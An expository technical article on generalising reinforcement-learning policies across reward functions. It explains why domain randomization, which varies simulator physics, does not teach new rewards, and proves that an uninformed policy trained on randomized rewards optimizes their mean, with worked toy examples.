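# Generalising reinforcement-learning policies across reward functions, and why domain randomization does not do it

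## Policies, tasks and the three ways tasks can differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes and so defines what the agent is supposed to do. A simulated cheetah learns to run forwards if it is rewarded for forward speed, and backwards if it is rewarded for backward speed. Training produces a policy, which maps situations to actions, usually for only one reward function. A designer who wants the same robot to do something else generally has to train again.

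That is wasteful, because most of what the policy had to learn (how the legs work, how the floor pushes back) has not changed. Researchers therefore want a single policy that can serve many reward functions. In domain randomization, the designer trains one policy in a simulator and randomly changes the simulator's physics or appearance every episode. This can prepare the policy for physics it did not encounter in training, but does not by itself prepare it for a new reward function. The reasons depend on exactly what differs between two tasks and what information the policy has.

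### The decision problem

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which came out of operations research in the 1950s. It has six parts:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, P_0, r, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, $r(s,a)$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means we assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

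The dynamics and the reward function are separate entries in that list. The physics of a robot arm are the same whether the designer rewards opening a drawer or closing it.

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent follows it for an episode, a run of steps from a starting state to some end point, and collects a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$. The return is the discounted sum of those rewards:

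$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t.$$

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away adds about 37% of what the same reward would add now. Discounting is partly a training device. Irpan and Song (2019) remark in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that researchers commonly set $\gamma = 1$ when they report how well a policy did.

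The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G \mid s_0 = s \,\right].$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return under the reward function $r$. If $r$ changes, the same policy can go from excellent to useless, even though its behaviour and the environment's dynamics stay the same.

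### From one task to a distribution of tasks

A task, in this vocabulary, is one MDP. A task distribution is a set of MDPs with a probability for each, from which the world draws one per episode. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, gave the idea its usual formal dress. They add a variable $c$, the context, and a function that turns each context into an MDP:

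$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P^{c}, r^{c}, P_0^{c}).$$

All these MDPs share their states and actions. Anything else may depend on $c$, which stays fixed for the whole episode. One example is blood sugar in diabetes patients, which behaves differently depending on age and gender. Another is a website whose visitors differ in age, income and device, and the site may not know any of these when a new visitor arrives.

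The context $c$ can be treated as part of the state. Hallak and colleagues thought this clumsy, since no episode passes from one context to another and the enlarged state space therefore splits into disconnected parts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does it anyway. The choice makes no mathematical difference, but the survey's version makes it easy to ask whether the agent observes $c$ or only the rest of the state, which matters a great deal when the reward function depends on $c$.

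The score of a policy on a task distribution is its expected return, averaged over contexts:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[ \sum_{t} \gamma^t r^{c}(s_t, a_t) \right] \right].$$

Researchers often train on some contexts and test on others. In Procgen, a set of video games whose levels are generated from random seeds, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed seeds and test on the full range.

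A much smaller task distribution is enough to show what goes wrong when the reward function varies. An agent opens one of three doors and collects the payoff behind it, and the episode ends. Before each episode, one of two reward functions, A or B, is drawn with equal probability.

| | Left door | Middle door | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Reward B | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The doors look the same under A and B, and they open the same way. Only the payoffs differ.

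### Observation, dynamics, reward

Two tasks can differ in what the agent observes, in the dynamics, or in the reward function. A self-driving car, which Kirk and colleagues use as an example, meets all three. Fog and dusk change what the cameras record. A wet road changes how the car responds to the brakes. A new destination changes where the car ought to go, and leaves the cameras and the brakes exactly as they were. (The survey counts the starting state as a fourth kind of difference. It matters in practice, since a newly generated game level is largely a new starting layout, but it changes neither the laws of the world nor the goal.)

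Some of these differences are harder for a single policy to handle than others. Irpan and Song propose checking whether one policy is optimal for every task in the set, a test they call the principle of unchanged optimality. Versions of a platform game that differ only in wall texture pass, because the best move is still to jump when the gap arrives. Simulated robot tasks that differ in gravity generally fail if the policy's input doesn't indicate the gravity. In many standard robot simulations, that input consists of the positions and velocities of the joints at one instant. Gravity affects acceleration, which can't be determined from a single instant, so the policy receives identical inputs in two tasks that require different actions.

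Even when gravity is hidden, it can be inferred from the robot's acceleration over a few steps. A change of reward function can't be inferred from the states, because the same actions still lead to the same states with the same probabilities. Similarly, a driver can't work out a passenger's destination from how the car handles. The evidence is in the rewards, which an ordinary policy does not take as input. Kirk and colleagues therefore say that where the reward varies, the policy often needs some indication of it, or no single policy can solve all the tasks.

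Their survey also shows that researchers had rarely isolated this case. It lists 55 environments for testing generalization, many of which vary several things at once.

| What varies between tasks | Environments that vary it | Environments that vary nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 42 | 9 |
| Observation | 29 | 10 |
| Reward | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamics | 19 | 1 |

This pattern is partly a matter of convenience, since re-colouring a simulated world is easy, whereas varying the reward requires the designer to decide how the agent will learn which reward is in force. It is also partly convention. The contextual MDP allows $r^c$ to vary, but papers that adopt it often hold the reward fixed. Hallak and colleagues did so in the original paper to simplify the writing. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (2023) defines a family of tasks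 with changing dynamics and changing rewards, then sets $r^c = r$ for every context because its subject is the dynamics. This is a legitimate choice, but it means that a result about "generalizing across tasks" may not apply to new rewards, and the reader has to check which parts of the MDP varied.

### What counts as one policy

"One policy for many tasks" can mean at least three things, and whether a project is possible depends on which one the researcher means.

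The simplest is the policy already defined, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which chooses actions from the current state alone. Sometimes this is enough because the state reveals the task. For example, a controller that observes four legs and a ball can make a decent guess. Often, though, the state doesn't contain enough information. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) presents Newt, a single agent trained on 200 simulated tasks, including the RoboDesk family, in which a robot arm works at a desk. The input in every RoboDesk task is the position and velocity of the arm and the objects, which doesn't indicate which object the arm should move. A policy is uninformed if its inputs carry no information about which reward function applies. At the three doors, any policy that uses only the current state is uninformed.

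A policy may also have memory. It then chooses on the strength of the whole history, $\pi(a \mid s_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, s_t)$, typically with a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary from step to step. Such a policy can behave differently in two tasks that look alike at the start, provided something in its experience tells them apart. This is the territory of meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), where the agent learns to work out from recent experience which task it faces. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem as one of partial observability: the true state is the pair (task, ordinary state), and the agent observes only the second half. Because the hidden half includes the reward function, meta-RL does something unusual and feeds the last reward back in as part of the observation,

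$$o_t = (s_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}).$$

Memory can matter even when the agent observes the full state. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that training on a limited number of conditions has the same effect as hiding part of the state, because under a new condition the agent cannot be sure which environment it is in.

The remaining possibility is to tell the policy what the task is. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the notation $\pi(a \mid s, \tau)$ for such a policy, where $\tau$ identifies the task, and notes that without $\tau$ the agent must infer the task from interaction. Multi-task reinforcement learning, which trains one agent on a fixed set of tasks, normally gives the agent this information. Beck and colleagues call multi-task RL an easier version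 of meta-RL, since the agent doesn't have to find out what the task is.

How a policy is told which task it faces matters as much as whether it is told. A bare index ("task 37") distinguishes the training tasks but is useless for a new task, because the policy has never learned what the new index means. Hansen and colleagues instead gave Newt a written instruction for each task. This raised its average score over the 200 training tasks from 0.371 without instructions to 0.438, on a scale where 1 is roughly full marks. Task indices did about as well on those tasks. The argument for language is that it can also describe a new task.

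### Zero-shot, few-shot, and a head start

Reports of success on a task that was not in the training set can mean different things.

Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot success strictly, allowing no further training and no data from the test task before the evaluated episode. A policy with memory may still adapt during that episode. Zero-shot reinforcement learning, the branch that deals specifically with new reward functions, uses a slightly different rule. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) consider a family of MDPs that are identical except for $r$, and require a good policy for any reward function in the family with no fine-tuning, planning or "substantial computation" at test time.

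"Zero-shot" means that the agent takes no training steps on the new task. It still needs information about the reward function, because otherwise it could not know what the task is. In the methods that *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the designer supplies a small number of states labelled with the new reward, and a quick regression turns the labels into a list of numbers that specifies the task for the policy.

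Di Ventura and colleagues admit that nobody has fixed a limit on how much computation counts as substantial. As a reference point, they offer "instant extraction", which means that the computation needed to obtain the new policy should not grow with the number of behaviours the system has stored. Giving the policy a description of the reward meets this standard, but searching all the stored behaviours for the best one does not. They place such a search in what they call a fuzzy region, although researchers commonly accept it as zero-shot.

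Few-shot adaptation allows the agent some practice. Beck and colleagues define the "shot" $K$ as the number of episodes in which the agent may explore freely before its return counts, so with $K = 0$ every episode counts. Their example is a robot chef delivered to a kitchen where it does not know which cupboard holds the pots. One could train the robot in a single kitchen and then fine-tune it in the customer's. Meta-RL would instead train it across many kitchens so that it learns how to adapt to a new one quickly. In a simpler test problem, an agent must find a goal somewhere on a circle around it. A meta-trained agent does this within a handful of episodes, whereas ordinary training from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps.

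The weakest sense is reuse of weights, where the network trained on the old tasks becomes the starting point for more reinforcement learning on the new one. This often works well. Hansen and colleagues tested Newt on 20 unseen tasks. Before any further training it scored 0.192, against 0.013 for an untrained network. After 100,000 training steps on each task it reached 0.868, against 0.480 for a network trained from scratch. Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran a similar test on 28 held-out tasks with a different agent, which scored 0.13 initially and 0.62 after 200,000 steps.

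Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned on each task separately, so 0.868 is the score of twenty policies that began as the same policy. The single general policy scored 0.192, and even that result was fragile. When Newt was instructed to push an object whose name had not occurred in training, it succeeded 0.3% of the time. Replacing the name with "cube", which was the wrong word but a familiar one, raised success to 21%. For picking objects up, the same substitution lowered success from 10.5% to zero.

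Fine-tuning on new tasks can also make an agent much worse at its old ones. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention*, started from an agent trained on 70 tasks and trained it further on 10 new ones together. With plain fine-tuning, the agent kept about 35% of its average score on the original 70. With their method, which penalizes the network for drifting from its old outputs on stored examples, it kept 93.5%. They too report a "zero-shot" score, but it counts as adaptation under the strict definition in Kirk and colleagues' survey, because the agent first explores each new task at random and uses the rewards it finds to pick the most similar old task.

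## What domain randomization does and when it works

Reinforcement learning on a physical robot is slow and can damage the robot, because the algorithm needs many attempts and begins by trying actions more or less at random. Researchers therefore usually train in a simulator and copy the finished policy to the robot. No simulator matches reality exactly, and training tends to find policies that depend on the simulator's mistakes, such as a grip that works only because the simulated friction is too high. In domain randomization, the designer trains the policy in many different simulators instead of looking for one correct one, hoping that a policy that works in all of them will also work on the real robot.

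### The training loop

Before training, the designer lists the simulator's adjustable parameters (masses, friction, motor strength, colours, camera position) and chooses a range for each. The loop then runs once per episode:

1. Draw a value for every parameter, usually uniformly from its range.
2. Build a simulator with those values.
3. Run the current policy in it for one episode and record the states, actions and rewards.
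4. Update the policy on that record with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm.
5. Go back to step 1 and draw new values.

If $\mu$ stands for the list of drawn values, $\rho$ for the distribution they come from and $P^{\mu}$ for the dynamics of the simulator built with them, the loop searches for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P^{\mu}}\left[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \right] \right].$$

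This is an average return over simulators. It has the same form as the score of a policy on a task distribution, with $\mu$ as the context, except that $r$ has no superscript. The parameters affect which state comes next, but not the reward function. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) includes this restriction in its definition, which lets domain randomization change anything in the task's MDP "with the exception of keeping R and γ constant", where R is the reward function.

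The convention fits the method's purpose, because a designer who wants a robot to push a box knows the task but not the friction of the real floor. The designer could also draw a new reward function in step 1. The loop would still run, but it would produce a policy for the average of the rewards, as the next section proves.

### From images to robot hands

Mehta and colleagues credit the uniform version of the method to *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017). Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to find an object on a table from a single camera image, rather than training a policy. They made their simulated scenes deliberately unrealistic, with a random flat colour, gradient or chequered pattern on every surface, varied light and camera positions, and up to ten irrelevant objects on the table. The idea was that with enough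 variety, reality would look to the network like "just another variation". The network's average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam photographs of real objects, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Tobin and colleagues acknowledge that others had tried similar things. Sadeghi and Levine, for example, had flown a real quadrotor with a controller trained only on varied synthetic images.

The same year, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the simulator's physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, from a quarter to four times its nominal value, and the damping of each joint, from a fifth to twenty times the default. They did little to match the simulator to the real arm, and they trained the policy only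 in simulation.

OpenAI then combined the two kinds of randomization. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. Their physics ranges were narrower and mostly centred on measured values (friction, for example, varied by 30% either way). Training took a lot of computing, with 384 machines generating about two years of simulated experience per hour.

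OpenAI's next hand project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), removed much of the work of choosing ranges manually. According to *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023), the ranges start with almost no width, and the training program tests the policy at the edge of each range and widens the range when the policy does well there.

### Variations that the policy can ignore

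These projects did not distinguish visual variation from variation in the dynamics. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (Slaoui, Clements and colleagues, 2019) separates the two, because visual variation should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, whereas variation in the dynamics should make the agent adjust it.

Take the visual kind. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) contains a short formal account of why it works. Suppose an image $o(x, e)$ depends on something relevant, $x$, such as the position of an object, and on something irrelevant, $e$, such as its texture. The two are independent, and the right answer $y$ depends on $x$ only. Training minimizes the error averaged over both:

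$$\mathbb{E}_e\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x, e}\left[\, l(o(x,e),\, y) \,\right].$$

Since $e$ carries no information about $y$, a network whose answer depends on the texture does no better on average and usually does worse. Training therefore pushes the network towards answers that do not depend on the texture.

Irpan and Song proposed the principle of unchanged optimality, which requires that a single policy can be optimal in every environment. They took the idea from image classification, where a single classifier can correctly label a photograph of a dog even after someone brightens or mirrors it. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee the equivalent for policies, so they want designers to check for it. When the principle holds, the policy that is best on average across environments is also best in each one.

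Even when one policy is optimal in every randomized environment, training may not find it. Slaoui and colleagues randomized the background colour in a game where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The best move doesn't depend on the background, so one policy is optimal for every colour. But an agent trained on an eighth of all possible colours learned more slowly than one trained only on white, and an agent trained on half of all colours ended up worse. Its scores also varied a lot from colour to colour, so it had apparently learned different behaviour for different backgrounds. In a car-racing game, an agent trained on the full range of colours failed to learn. To fix this, the researchers trained on a single background and penalized the network whenever a change of colour changed its internal features.

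### Variations that the policy has to identify

Gravity changes which action is best, and a memoryless policy that observes only joint positions and velocities can't adjust to it. Some policy still has the highest average return across gravities, but it isn't the best for any particular gravity. Irpan and Song accept that this may be good enough for someone who only wants a robust controller.

If no single behavior works well across all the randomized parameter values, the policy needs more information. The designer can add the parameter's value to the input, which is easy in a simulator but not on a real robot whose friction nobody has measured. A separate network can estimate the parameter from recent states and actions. Or the policy can take that history as input and learn during training how to use it.

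Here is a small example of the last option. A corridor has 21 cells. The agent starts in the middle one and has to reach the right-hand end, ten cells away, in as few steps as possible. It has two buttons, left and right, and before each episode a coin toss decides whether the buttons work normally or in reverse. The agent observes its position but not the result of the toss.

An agent that always presses right arrives in 10 steps if the controls are normal, but if they are reversed, it walks to the left wall and stays there. An agent without memory does best by pressing at random, which takes 310 steps on average. Any bias towards one button adds more steps under one setting of the controls than it saves under the other.

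An agent with memory presses right once and checks which way it moved. If it moved right, the controls are normal and it carries on, arriving in 10 steps. If it moved left, the controls are reversed and it is now 11 cells from the goal, so it presses left 11 times and arrives in 12 steps. The average is 11 steps, against 10 for an agent that knows the setting from the start. The difference would still be one step if the corridor were a thousand cells long.

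The agent learned the setting without a reward, from a single transition: where it was, what it pressed and where it went. Suppose instead that the controls always worked normally and the coin toss decided which end of the corridor held the goal. Each press would then move the agent the same way whatever the toss result, so the agent could not learn which way to go from its movements along the corridor.

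Working out the physics from experience in this way, without computing an explicit estimate, is called implicit system identification. It depends on the parameters staying the same for the whole episode, which is why the loop draws them only at the start. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their hand controller a recurrent network because they expected it to infer, from the first moments of an episode, properties such as how heavy the block was or how fast a finger could move.

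Peng and colleagues tested how much memory helped. They compared four policies in simulation and on the real arm.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized physics, recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized physics, last 8 states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized physics, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Fixed physics, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

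Randomization raised the success rate from zero to two in three, and adding recurrent memory eliminated most of the remaining failures. The recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time after the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid.

The evidence for identification is a little weaker than it looks, partly because there were few trials. Giving the policy eight steps of history barely helped on the real arm, although a few transitions can in principle reveal a lot about friction and mass. Irpan and Song say the recurrent policy encoded the parameters in its internal state, but Peng and colleagues measured how often the policy succeeded and did not examine what its memory contained. Some of the factors that mattered most were also not physics in the usual sense. Success on the real arm fell to 29% when they stopped randomizing the delay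 between actions and to 25% without simulated sensor noise, compared with 64% when they fixed the masses of the arm's segments.

The puck's target also changed from episode to episode, and the reward depended on the target, so strictly speaking the reward function did vary. But Peng and colleagues gave the policy the target as an input. In their network, the target bypassed the recurrent memory because it carried no information about the dynamics. Similarly, the robot hand's policy received the rotation still needed to reach the requested orientation. In both projects, the policy had to infer the physics but received the goal as an input.

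### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked how much a policy can lose by training in randomized simulators and never in the real world. They model the training loop as a latent MDP. There is a set of $M$ simulators with the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics. Each episode takes place in one of them, drawn with equal probability, and the agent is not told which. They assume that the real environment, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is one of the $M$, and that training succeeds completely, so that it returns the policy with the highest average return among all policies with memory. The sim-to-real gap is what this policy loses in the real environment compared with the best policy for that environment:

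$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}(s_1) - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}(s_1).$$

With $H$ steps per episode and at most one unit of reward per step, the gap can't exceed $H$, but how fast it grows with $H$ matters. If it grows in proportion to $H$, the policy never stops making mistakes. If it grows more slowly, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer.

All their positive results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within $D$ steps on average, so that no early mistake is permanent. Without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, because the agent might make a mistake it can't undo while it is still finding out which environment it is in.

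Suppose also that any two simulators differ noticeably in at least one state and action, by an amount $\delta$. Then the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of $H$. This is the corridor again: the agent performs the revealing action, identifies the environment and acts optimally from then on. If some simulators are nearly identical, the agent may never tell them apart, but then confusing them costs little, and the gap is at most of order

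$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can do fundamentally better in that case, because for any policy there is a set of simulators on which its gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. A similar upper bound on the gap holds for infinitely many simulators, such as a continuous range of friction values, but it is divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one. A very wide range makes that probability small and the guarantee weak.

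The proof compares the trained policy with an explicit strategy, such as "identify the simulator, then act optimally". Suppose that strategy loses at most $C$ in any of the $M$ simulators. The trained policy has the best average return, so its losses summed over all $M$ simulators are at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, so its loss in any single simulator, including the real one, is also at most $MC$. The remaining step is to find a good explicit strategy, and every good one uses memory. A memoryless policy can't identify the simulator, so in the worst case its gap grows in proportion to $H$ however well the designer trains it.

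Chen and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to rewards that depend on the hidden parameters. But the histories in their analysis contain states and actions, not rewards, so the guarantee extends only if the policy also observes its rewards or if the change of reward comes with a detectable change in the dynamics. For example, an agent can move freely between two rooms, and a coin toss before the episode decides which room gives a reward of 1 per step and which gives nothing. The dynamics are the same either way, so the history doesn't reveal which room has the reward. The policy's returns in the two cases always add up to $H$, so in one of them it gets at most $H/2$, while an agent that knew which room had the reward would get about $H$.

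Newer theory addresses how to choose the ranges. In offline domain randomization, the designer uses recorded data from the real robot to decide which simulators to sample. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a version that fits a bell-shaped distribution over the parameters by choosing the one that makes the recorded transitions most likely. They prove that this distribution concentrates on the true parameters as the data grow if, among other conditions, the simulator depends smoothly on its parameters and the data cover enough situations to distinguish one parameter value from another. If the data can't distinguish them, the estimate converges to the set of distributions that fit the data equally well. They also tighten the bound of Chen and colleagues for clearly distinct simulators, from the cube of a logarithm in $H$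 to a single logarithm.

These main theorems concern the fitted distribution. They don't show how much better the resulting policy will do on the robot, and they don't cover rewards. The data consist of states, actions and next states, so two simulators that differ only in their reward function make the data equally likely, and more data of this kind would never help to choose between them.

### What it costs to make the ranges wide

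Designers rarely know the real parameters and are tempted to make every range wide to be safe. Mehta and colleagues tested a wide range in LunarLander, a simple game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. They varied only the strength of the main engine, drawing values from 8 to 20 around a default of 13. Every agent they trained could land with an engine strength above 12. With weaker engines, the agent trained uniformly on the whole range often failed, because most of its training had been on easy cases. An agent trained only between 8 and 11 did better over the entire range, including on engines stronger than any it had trained with.

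Active Domain Randomization learns which simulators to sample. A second network is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour in the default simulator from its behaviour in randomized ones. When the two are easy to distinguish, the randomized parameters must be changing how the policy behaves, so the method samples those parameters more often. In LunarLander, this performed almost as well as sampling from a hand-picked range. On two tasks with a small real robot arm, with 125 trials per method in each setting, it did as well as uniform randomization or better, with more consistent results. The limits of the range still have to be chosen sensibly. When the lower limit of engine strength was first set at 6, the sampler concentrated on engines too weak to land with, and the policies degenerated.

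Tiboni and colleagues describe the general problem as trading optimality for robustness. A policy that has to do acceptably on both ice and rubber tends to move in a way that is safe on both but slower than necessary on rubber. Memory reduces this loss of speed only if the policy can quickly work out which surface it is on. Tiboni and colleagues' method gradually widens the randomization ranges as long as the policy still succeeds in at least a chosen fraction of episodes (they used half).

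They tested it on a robot arm that pushes a box with an unknown centre of mass, randomizing 17 parameters. On the real arm, their policies succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 13% for policies trained without randomization and none for policies trained on the full ranges from the start. The full-range policies had failed to learn the task, with a success rate of only 0.02% even in simulation, rather than becoming too cautious. So the order in which the policy meets the variations matters, not only how wide the final ranges are.

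The caution is clearer in another of their experiments, with a simulated one-legged hopping robot. They counted an episode as a success if its return passed a threshold, and tried three thresholds. As the ranges widened, the typical return fell short of the best the policy could have achieved by about as much as each threshold allowed.

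## Randomizing a reward the policy cannot see

If the designer redraws the reward function before each episode, a robot arm might be rewarded for opening a drawer in some episodes and for closing it in others, with no input indicating which. Training then optimizes the average of those rewards, which may describe a task nobody wants.

### The average return is the return of the average reward

The proof uses a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state. Rewards here can depend on the action too, so the share is split by action:

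$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\left[\, p^{\pi}_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p^{\pi}_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\, p^{\pi}_2(s,a) + \cdots \right],$$

where $p^{\pi}_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. These shares add up to 1. The expected return under a reward function $r$ is each share multiplied by the reward earned there, added up and rescaled:

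$$J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that spends 70% of its discounted time where the reward is 1 per step, and the rest where it is 0, has a return of 70.

The policy and the dynamics determine $d^{\pi}$. The reward function has no effect on it if the policy is uninformed. Now draw $r$ at random, with the dynamics and the starting state independent of the draw, and write $\bar r$ for the mean reward, $\bar r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_r[r(s,a)]$. Because $d^{\pi}$ is the same for every $r$, the average moves inside the sum:

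$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[J_r(\pi)\right] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[r(s,a)\right] = J_{\bar r}(\pi).$$

This holds for every uninformed policy, so the one with the highest average return is the optimal policy for $\bar r$.

Memory doesn't help if the policy remembers only states and actions. Each history has the same probability under every reward function, so $d^{\pi}$ still doesn't depend on $r$ and the same two-line argument still holds. The problem is then an ordinary MDP with reward $\bar r$, and every MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy without memory. The argument doesn't cover a policy that remembers its past rewards, because those do depend on $r$.

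The result is older than domain randomization. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were trying to infer an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. Usually many reward functions fit, so they computed a probability for each and asked which policy to follow. Their answer was the optimal policy for the mean reward, which spared them "a difficult direct minimization" over policies. (They state the theorem for every norm that might combine the losses at different starting states into one number. The proof compares expected returns, so it covers the plain sum. If only the largest loss counts, another policy can be better.)

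Their proof assumes finitely many states. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) extend it to general state spaces in *Supervised Reward Inference*. The only delicate step is swapping the average over rewards with the average over trajectories, and bounded returns are enough to justify it. They needed the result because they train a network to predict rewards from human behaviour by minimizing squared error. Such a network predicts the mean of the plausible rewards, which the lemma shows is the right reward to optimize if nothing more is known.

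Redrawing the reward is therefore a noisy way of training on $\bar r$. Two reward distributions with the same mean have the same best uninformed policy. If the simulated cheetah is rewarded for forward speed in half the episodes and for backward speed in the other half, the mean reward is zero everywhere, so all policies do equally well. If the reward also subtracts a little for effort, the best policy is to stand still.

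### The three doors, solved

Averaged over rewards A and B, the left, middle and right doors give 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, so the best policy that cannot observe the reward always opens the middle door and earns 0.6 under both. A policy that could observe the reward would open the left door under A and the right door under B, earning 1 every time.

The middle door is not the best choice under either A or B. Training on both rewards has produced a policy that is optimal for their mean, a third reward that never occurs. If the middle door paid 0.4 instead, the mean reward would be (0.5, 0.4, 0.5), and always opening the left door would be an optimal policy for it. That policy would be perfect under A but useless under B.

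More training can't close the gap between 0.6 and 1, and neither can a larger network. The gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_r\left[\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\right] - \max_{\pi} J_{\bar r}(\pi),$$

the average of the best returns minus the best average return. It is never negative.

It can be zero, though, when one policy is optimal for every reward function in the distribution. This is Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality, applied to rewards. The simplest case is a set of rewards that differ only in scale. If B gave exactly twice A's reward at every door, the left door would be best under both. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the rewards share an optimal policy, a policy that is optimal for the mean reward is optimal for all of them (ignoring rewards with probability zero). The shared policy has the highest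 possible average return, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward must match it. Since that policy can't beat the best return under any single reward, it must achieve the best return under each one.

Randomizing the reward does no harm when the differences between rewards don't affect what the agent should do, but in that case the agent effectively has only one task.

### What a partial description is worth

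Most methods for serving many rewards give the policy some description of the current one, usually a short list of numbers $z$, the task vector. A short list can't distinguish every possible reward function, so several of them end up with the same $z$. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, works out what the policy should do then. For each $z$, the best policy is the optimal policy for

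$$r_z(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s) \mid z \,\right],$$

the mean of all the rewards that share that $z$, weighted by their probabilities. The proof is the one above, applied separately to each group. If $z$ is always the same, there is one group and we are back at the mean reward. If every reward has its own $z$, each group has one member and the policy is fully informed. Everything in between depends, as Ollivier puts it, on deciding "which rewards to lump together under the same policy".

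The result also holds when $z$ is noisy. Suppose that before the agent opens a door, it receives a signal, "A" or "B", which is correct with probability $q \ge 0.5$. When the signal is "A", the expected payoffs are $q$ for the left door, 0.6 for the middle and $1-q$ for the right. If $q$ is 0.8, the agent should open the left door, which earns 0.8 on average. If $q$ is 0.55, it should ignore the signal and open the middle door. The signal raises the agent's expected payoff only when $q$ is above 0.6.

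Ollivier points out that each policy is optimal for some definite reward $r_z$ even when the task is uncertain, so uncertainty does not make the policy more cautious or more random. If the agent can reach the state where $r_z$ is highest and stay there, then, with little discounting, it goes straight there and stays. At the doors with $q = 0.8$, the agent opens the left door every time the signal is "A", although it will get nothing in a fifth of those episodes.

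### Dynamics do not average

Randomized physics works differently. A policy trained on many frictions is not simply the optimal policy for the average friction, and a small example shows why.

A delivery robot has to cross a drawbridge to collect a parcel, then cross it again to bring the parcel back. The bridge is either down all day or up all day, with equal probability, and the robot doesn't know which. A delivery earns a reward of 1. Without discounting, a robot that heads for the bridge earns 0.5 on average, because a bridge that is down for the first crossing is still down for the second.

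Averaging the dynamics gives a bridge that is down with probability one half at each crossing, independently, so the robot succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. If the robot can instead collect a nearby parcel worth 0.3 without crossing the bridge, the nearby parcel is the better choice in the averaged model, but crossing the bridge is better in the real situation.

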